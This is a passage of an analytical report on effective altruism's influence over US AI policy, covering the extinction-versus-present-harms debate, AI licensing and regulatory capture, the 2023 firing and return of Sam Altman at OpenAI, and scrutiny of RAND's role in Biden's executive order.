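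Some lawmakers had noticed the imbalance. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a December 2023 Politico feature, quoted Representative Ted Lieu wondering why technology-funded groups talked to him about catastrophe while very few asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Representative Valerie Foushee called extinction scenarios "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about existential risks but added that most Americans did not realise AI was already sorting their job applications.

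The network's defenders thought Congress could deal with both kinds of risk. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that working on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research, and that before COVID, critics had called the foundation's pandemic work speculative. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, also said Washington should address both. But he called concerns about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI. Critics of the network had made the opposite charge, that its focus on catastrophic risk crowded out concerns like these.

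The same argument took place in science journals. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but it doesn't settle how a senator should divide a limited number of hearings between extinction and present risks.

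Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about one kind of AI risk, existential or immediate, makes people care less about the other. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms in the first experiment, how likely and serious those harms were in the second, and all three in the third.

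The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
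| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would be serious (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a drop that narrowly missed significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample in the third study, and the drop did not reappear. In every group, including the control group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

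This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both at once, but weak evidence about Congress. A survey respondent can give two problems high scores, while a committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons cannot spend it on facial recognition. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas a Washington researcher told Politico that the network's influence came from constant repetition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

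The evidence from Congress gives the charge limited support. Only one of Schumer's nine Insight Forums was mainly about catastrophic risk, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before the first Horizon fellow arrived, so it is hard to blame the fellows for its failure to pass one in 2023.

It is also unclear how much of the interest in extinction came from the network. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the related claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people more worried. ChatGPT and the investment that followed could also explain lawmakers' interest in extinction. Politico's critics could still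 be right that the network strengthened that interest, because its experts were there to answer when lawmakers asked what could go wrong.

Crowding-out is more plausible among researchers, who need grants. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win more money from Open Philanthropy. The center denied that its work was directed at existential threats and said it had begun studying large-scale biological dangers long before the foundation's first grant. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said that many technologists disagreed with the movement but had no funding or organisations to make their case. Several groups concerned with present harms, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, did organise a briefing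 on Capitol Hill in September 2023, which Booker attended. But Raji thought the network had more money and coordinated better.

### Who would have gained from licensing?

In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. Several people in the network wanted something similar. Alstott had circulated his proposal, Jason Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of CNAS had supported it. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) reported that a newer group, the Center for AI Policy, was asking Congress to require permits for "high-risk" systems and to let regulators pause projects in an emergency.

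Raji argued that licensing would entrench the existing giants because only some companies could cope with it. This is the classic model of regulatory capture, described by the economist George Stigler in 1971, in which established companies support strict rules because new competitors find them harder to meet.

Levine replied that the opposite would happen, because rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed.

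An example with made-up numbers shows that each side was partly right. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $10 million in testing, security and paperwork for each model. One version of the rule applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, while another applies to all models.

| Developer | Training cost | Added cost if the rule starts at $100m | Added cost if the rule covers everyone |
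|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $1 billion | $10m (1%) | $10m (1%) |
| Challenger | $120 million | $10m (8%) | $10m (8%) |
| Start-up | $20 million | none | $10m (50%) |

With the threshold, the start-up pays nothing and gains an advantage over both larger companies, as Levine said. But the challenger pays eight times as much as the leader in proportion to its training budget, which supports Raji's argument. A company that increases its training budget from $95 million to $105 million also raises its total cost by $20 million, so it may decide to stay small. The version without a threshold is much worse for competition, because it raises the start-up's costs by half.

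A threshold's effect can also change over time. If lawmakers set it in computing power, smaller companies will cross it as chips get cheaper. If they set it in dollars, powerful models may eventually cost too little to be covered.

Licensing could also protect established companies more than a fixed compliance cost would. A company that needs a licence before it can start work may lose months to a slow regulator, and a company that already has one would benefit from the delay. The 2023 proposals were too vague for anyone to calculate these costs, so neither Raji nor Levine could prove the point.

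### Which companies wanted it

If licensing was a plan to protect the companies closest to the network, those companies should have supported it. OpenAI did. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) reported that Altman told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was critical, and he called for licensing of companies that develop advanced AI. But Anthropic, which had much closer ties to Open Philanthropy, was sceptical. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". His tweet was not a formal company position, and Anthropic would not comment on the record to Politico. Still, if licensing was meant to benefit Anthropic, it is odd that Clark opposed it in public while one of the company's trustees, Matheny, recommended it to Congress.

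Other large companies fought such rules. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (May 2024) described a loose campaign against the rules by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Lieu had said a year earlier that cutting-edge AI "freaked" him out, but by then he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) contrasted Altman's earlier support for broad regulation with OpenAI's more recent efforts to avoid it.

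The opponents also had far more money for lobbying. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent nearly $100,000 on it in the last three months of 2023. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the Center for AI Policy argued that big technology companies were trying to block every mandatory safeguard instead of helping to make the rules narrower and better.

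Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of these experts also feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. People in only three interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One of the two, an economist, said that regulatory barriers meant little when training a model could cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they were already doing, so that competitors would have to pay for it too.

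The sample was small, and the lead researcher, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, which critics had accused of serving the network. But the team did not interview anyone working for a company that developed general-purpose AI, and experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. Their examples included companies warning that regulation would help China win an AI race, or that safety rules would hold back innovation. These are arguments against regulation, while the network was mostly arguing for more of it.

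### Could sincere advocates still help the industry?

A sincere advocate can still give a self-interested company a respectable argument for rules that suit it, so Levine's defence that nobody was acting for money does not settle the matter. The economic theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the United States. Baptists believed the bans were right, and bootleggers made money from them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. One of Wei's interviewees, a think-tank leader, was similarly concerned that others with more selfish goals could co-opt the positions of companies that genuinely support regulation.

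This would be regulatory capture only if the companies that stood to benefit got the law they wanted, and Congress did not pass licensing. The main rule the network helped bring about was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, which placed some burden on the largest developers and gave them no obvious protection. Most of Wei's interviewees did not think AI policy in the United States had been captured, and the study warned that such accusations are often premature during an ongoing debate.

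The network might qualify as a case of capture under a broader definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article on AI regulation, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. The network did influence the executive order, but a civil rights group that persuaded Congress to ban biased hiring software would also meet this definition, which makes it too broad to distinguish capture from successful advocacy.

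Researchers who study capture in AI have mostly looked at companies. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) examined 100 articles about the EU's AI law and three international AI summits, including the one at Bletchley Park, and found 249 examples that fitted known patterns of corporate influence. This research applies only partly to the network, because Open Philanthropy was a charity, though it had close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give away any profits from his Anthropic shares, which answers the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself, but his foundation would still have more money to give if the company did well.

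### The accusation since 2025

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to Clark's essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the essay argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

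Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei then published a long statement saying the company supported start-ups and American leadership in AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* presented the statement as a response to Sacks.

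Sacks made the same argument about competition as Raji, but he used it to attack state regulation, while Raji wanted Congress to regulate the harms AI was already causing. Whether the state laws hurt start-ups depends on whether they apply to them, as in the example above. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether people in business are sincere when their accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, which may well prefer rules it can easily meet, but he would need to show that particular laws favour the company at the public's expense.

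In 2026 other critics made nearly the opposite complaint. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future over to AI, to lead the opposition to those companies. AI Frontiers published the article, as well as an essay by Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, about the danger of utilitarians at AI companies. The complaint now comes from within the AI safety field as well as from its opponents.

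Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism and now opposes it, focuses on money. Torres's *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. That prediction does not depend on whether the Amodeis call themselves effective altruists. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for directing more of its donations to other effective altruists. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was attacking the movement for spreading fear of AI. Critics told Forlini that these attacks were themselves a distraction from the public's growing concern.

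Sacks thinks Anthropic and its allies want too much regulation, and Williams thinks effective altruists will not support enough. Both could be right if the movement favours rules that Anthropic can accept but not rules that would stop the company from building more powerful systems. This is more of a concern than it was in 2023 because a safety group whose donors own Anthropic shares could lose future grants if a law sharply reduced the company's value.

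The charge would be easier to judge if more were known about which proposals EA funders had refused to support, and why. Some advocates of a pause in AI development were already complaining in 2023 that these funders would not pay for public campaigns for fear of losing influence inside the AI companies.

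## What did effective altruism have to do with the firing of Sam Altman?

Two people with close ties to effective altruism sat on OpenAI's board, which gave them direct power over a leading AI company. On 17 November 2023, they and two other directors fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Most of the evidence that has come out since, much of it given under oath, suggests that the four directors acted because they no longer trusted what Altman told them. This is a simpler explanation than the one investors, founders and journalists soon gave, that the firing was an effective altruist coup.

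### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Training large models turned out to cost far more than its donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept full control of the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure, it pointed out that most of its directors were independent and that the independent directors held no shares.

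The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* explained that the board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, meaning an autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but its licence would not cover AGI, and it had no seat on the board.

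Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. The directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed him on their own.

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before CSET. McCauley worked at RAND and sat on the board of the EA charity Effective Ventures. According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), William MacAskill had named McCauley that year as one of a small group of "senior figures" in effective altruism. Both women were directors of GovAI. Semafor counted D'Angelo as a third director with deep ties to effective altruism, but his ties were mainly to Dustin Moskovitz, through Asana and an earlier job at Facebook.

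OpenAI had played down these ties. Days before the firing, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists". The spokesperson added that the outside directors dealt with the movement on AI safety or offered "the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group". The first claim could be literally true if none of them used the label. The second was misleading about McCauley, who was a director of the movement's central charity. That claim also made the ties look worse when the crisis came, because journalists could disprove it by looking up a few biographies.

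### Five days in November

The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The article draws on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders.

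On Friday the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and it had not warned Microsoft. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned.

Staff heard different explanations over the weekend. Sutskever told them that the removal was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, and some took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them the removal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. The board negotiated over Altman's return, then on Sunday replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote that the board had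 not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", but did not give the reason. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that the directors' silence made Altman the hero of the story.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, almost the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman.

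The letter is weak evidence of what the staff thought about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Money probably mattered as well. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares, and employees who owned shares stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

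Murati could have helped the directors explain their decision, because she had supplied much of their evidence. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team that she had done so. Without her help, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little else, while Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could afford to hire its staff. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director and an associate of Musk, recalled at the trial that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them".

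### Safety or trust?

One explanation is that directors who feared advanced AI could wipe out humanity removed a chief executive who was building it too fast. Several facts fit this. Altman had been releasing products quickly and was trying to raise billions for a company that would make AI chips. Shear had said in September that he would slow AI development from a ten to a two. And when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that Sutskever confirmed the remark under questioning in the Musk case on 1 October 2025.

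Sutskever also described a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he was very unhappy about it but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. In a post that Marketing AI Institute reproduced, Toner wrote that she had not made the call happen and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Even if Sutskever is right, the call took place after the dismissal, so it is poor evidence of why the board fired Altman.

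The other explanation is that the directors fired Altman because they could not supervise a chief executive who misled them. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. In autumn 2023 he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She had complained to Altman in writing a year earlier about constant panic and changing priorities, and she testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

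Toner told the court that no single event caused the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley complained that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley also described repeated crises and a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, the Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Altman disputed this description of him in his testimony.

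The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had accurately explained its reasons in public. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. But it found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

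None of these witnesses was neutral, as the table shows.

| Source | Main cause given | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcap and Shear, November 2023 | Lightcap blamed poor communication; both ruled out a safety dispute | They were trying to hold the company together |
| WilmerHale, March 2024 | Loss of trust between Altman and the board | The new board hired the firm and published only a summary |
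| Sutskever, October 2025 | Lying and setting executives against each other | Much of his memo was second-hand, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI |
| Toner and McCauley, May 2026 | Dishonesty and resistance to oversight | They were defending their own decision |
| Murati, May 2026 | Bad management that undermined her work | She had supplied the complaints and then backed Altman's return |

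The people who gave these accounts had opposing interests, though, which makes their agreement more convincing. The new board wanted to keep Altman, yet it published a finding that the directors who fired him had stated their reasons accurately. Sutskever said within three days that he regretted his part in the firing, but two years later he confirmed that his memo had reflected his views.

Sutskever had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. D'Angelo, who had the weakest ties to effective altruism of the three outsiders, was probably the one who asked for the memo. He kept his seat after Altman returned, which would be odd if the problem had been a faction of effective altruists.

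The two explanations overlap where doubts about Altman's honesty concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Relying on Murati's account, Sutskever included a similar episode in his memo. He never asked the lawyer concerned, and admitted he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

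Directors who feared a catastrophe would take such a lie more seriously than most people. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to get a lot higher. But a director with no interest in effective altruism could have objected too. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no nonprofit board should accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but the principle he described is an ordinary one in nonprofit governance.

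Effective altruism played a part in the fight over Toner's seat. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that OpenAI executives had been discussing how to cut the company's links to the movement, and that some of their worries were about Toner. Meanwhile, Altman was trying to remove her over the article. Removing her could have strengthened his position on the board, which may be one reason the directors moved so fast. Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience.

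The movement's influence was therefore mostly indirect. It helps explain how Toner and McCauley joined the board, and perhaps why they were willing to risk the company's future, but not why Sutskever and Murati, who had no comparable ties, brought them the complaints.

The trial did not settle how honest Altman had been, because jurors did not have to decide whether he had misled the old board. On 18 May 2026 they took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

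### How the coup story spread

Very little of this evidence was public in November 2023, and rumours spread. Reuters suggested that a research advance called Q* had contributed to the firing, but other sources soon doubted this. Effective altruism was a more familiar explanation, because the FTX scandal had made it notorious a year earlier. On the Monday after the firing, Roberts (2023) compared OpenAI with FTX in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, but admitted that nobody yet knew how much the movement had contributed.

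Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if the firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the directors had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue them. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow AI down. Their opponents, often called accelerationists, expect AI to do far more good than harm and want to develop it quickly.

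Armstrong had qualified his claim with an "if", but Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, expressed no such doubt. At a conference the week before the firing, Khosla had dismissed concerns about the company's unusual structure. After the firing, he wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He concluded that the wrong board can damage a company and that the best companies follow their founders' vision.

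The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* gave the fullest version of the story. The opinion piece argued that since Lightcap had ruled out malfeasance, the reason must have been ideology. It left out that Lightcap had also ruled out safety in the same sentence. It then used the firing to call for scrutiny of CSET, the Washington think tank where Toner worked, and brought up Georgetown University's financial links to China.

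Some supporters of AI safety also accepted the ideological reading. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given millions to EA-linked groups, told Semafor that the crisis highlighted "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Khosla wanted founders to be freer of safety-minded directors, whereas Tallinn's remark is closer to an argument for government regulation, since a voluntary scheme had failed as soon as staff and investors resisted it.

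Other commentators expected the firing to backfire. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought an attempt to slow AI down would speed it up instead. Platformer wrote that the directors had been right to worry, but that the affair had made AI safety advocates look like "laughingstocks" and would discourage other companies from trying anything similar.

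Toner gave her side on a podcast in 2024, and sworn testimony followed in 2025 and 2026. By then the coup story had become useful to OpenAI. At Sutskever's deposition in 2025, the company's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked about Toner's ties to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky, apparently to suggest that Toner had favoured a competitor. Two years earlier, OpenAI had told reporters that its directors had only limited dealings with effective altruism.

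### What changed at OpenAI

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new members, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI added three directors with experience running large organisations, including a former head of the Gates Foundation. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that none of the three was known to have engaged with AI safety. Campbell, who was still at the company, also worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

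Sutskever resigned in May 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI had disbanded both Campbell's team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Campbell left because she saw no chance to continue her work there. The crisis was probably not the only cause. She testified that OpenAI had been shifting from research to products while she worked there, and Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had never given the Superalignment team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. The shift continued. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, OpenAI later dropped safety from its mission statement and reportedly disbanded a team called "mission alignment".

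The nonprofit survived in a weaker form. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* stressed that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's plans, listed the safeguards that remained. OpenAI kept its commitment to a board with an independent majority, and attorneys general can enforce 20 requirements they set for the restructuring. But the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it, one of the old board's most important powers.

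OpenAI's need for capital would have pushed it towards such a change even if the board had not fired Altman. But the crisis showed investors that a board with a duty to humanity could put their money at risk overnight, and it removed the directors most likely to resist the change.

No policymaker appears to be on record as changing position on AI because of the firing. Evans had suggested that the firing might matter more than six months of government forums on AI, but governments continued their work on AI policy. Within two weeks, sixteen countries, including the United States, had agreed to common standards for AI research, and President Biden's executive order stayed in force until January 2025. Senator Ted Cruz later used McCauley's post at RAND against the network, but that does not show the firing changed his mind. Some officials may have become warier of people with EA ties, but if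 so, they have not said that the events at OpenAI were the reason.

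## What did the attacks cost inside the US government?

While Joe Biden was president, attacks on the network's ties to effective altruism did little measurable damage in Washington. They led to hostile articles, letters from Congress and some unease inside RAND, but officials kept appointing people from the network and taking its advice. The only concrete loss may have been a research grant that the government had reportedly planned to give RAND. The network suffered much larger setbacks after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, mostly because the party in power had changed.

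### RAND and the executive order

In mid-December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October. The story relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. RAND's staff had worked mainly on Section 4, which contained the order's reporting requirement. The Commerce Department surveyed selected companies once in January 2024 and then proposed a rule requiring regular reports, according to LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law.

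Nobody disputed that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said its job was to do research and share it with policymakers. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quoted an anonymous AI researcher's complaint that RAND was "the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of just helping the administration draft its own ideas. In the researcher's view, this made RAND an "influence operation".

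However, RAND had made its recommendations in public six weeks before Biden signed the order. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the confidential licensing proposal that spring, gave six of them to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Senator Ted Cruz later wrote, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, that the order adopted all six. Outsiders could not have known that RAND staff had also given the White House what Politico called "substantial" written drafts.

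Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before they joined RAND. Bordelon, who wrote the Politico story, did not find that unusual, but told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that the bigger issue was their link to a movement associated with the top AI companies. Bordelon also said that Open Philanthropy's money made it hard to find sceptics in Washington who would speak on the record, and that think tanks with the same worries had become an echo chamber.

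Even if Open Philanthropy never influences what the groups it funds recommend, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among groups with different funders. An official who learns about the shared funder therefore has a reason to find the groups less credible.

Some of RAND's staff were uneasy. One employee said at the October meeting that the connection to Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*. Schreckinger wrote of a "wave of internal concern", but it is unclear from a recording of one meeting how many employees agreed.

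RAND does not seem to have lost access because of the story. The order stayed in force until Trump took office, and Matheny was still running RAND in 2026. Open Philanthropy gave him another $2.5 million to spend at his discretion, according to its page *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024). But RAND had to keep defending itself. In 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a 2017 speech Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum. He said effective altruists could find "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even fairly junior jobs could carry great influence. The speech made it hard for RAND to dismiss the story as guilt by association.

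RAND told Fox that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, although its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked. It also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it viewed AI, and that much of its work now dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan. RAND was trying to remain useful to a government whose supporters distrusted RAND's chief executive. This took effort, though think tanks normally try to stay useful to the government after an election.

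In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. It drew on further records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which were not about RAND's work on the order. Buchanan became one of the main architects of limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. That makes the case weaker than that of the Horizon fellows, whose pay came from outside government.

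Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner accepted that links to CSET did not prove that CSET's donors had dictated anyone's opinions. Still, the story shows that such a tie can attract suspicion long after an official leaves, since Matheny had left the White House in June 2022.

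### The House Science Committee's letter

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. After Biden's order, it set up the US AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. On 14 December 2023, a day or two before Politico's story about RAND, three Republican and three Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director about the new institute.

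Their first complaint was about how NIST planned to give out money. NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. The staff did not mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or when they briefed congressional staff on 11 December. A committee spokeswoman described these events to Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

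The lawmakers' second complaint was about the quality of the research. They wrote that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), a press release from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, quotes their warning that developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years". They asked for a briefing and told NIST to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists.

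In their letter, the lawmakers never mentioned effective altruism, and they mentioned RAND only in a footnote, which cited its report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. They also cited Deborah Raji, one of the critics in Politico's October investigation. This suggests that they knew the critics' arguments, but Raji is also a well-known researcher on how to test AI systems, so the citation is not evidence that the network's donors worried them. Some of the letter was about companies, and Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported that the lawmakers wanted to avoid funding research hidden by corporate secrecy.

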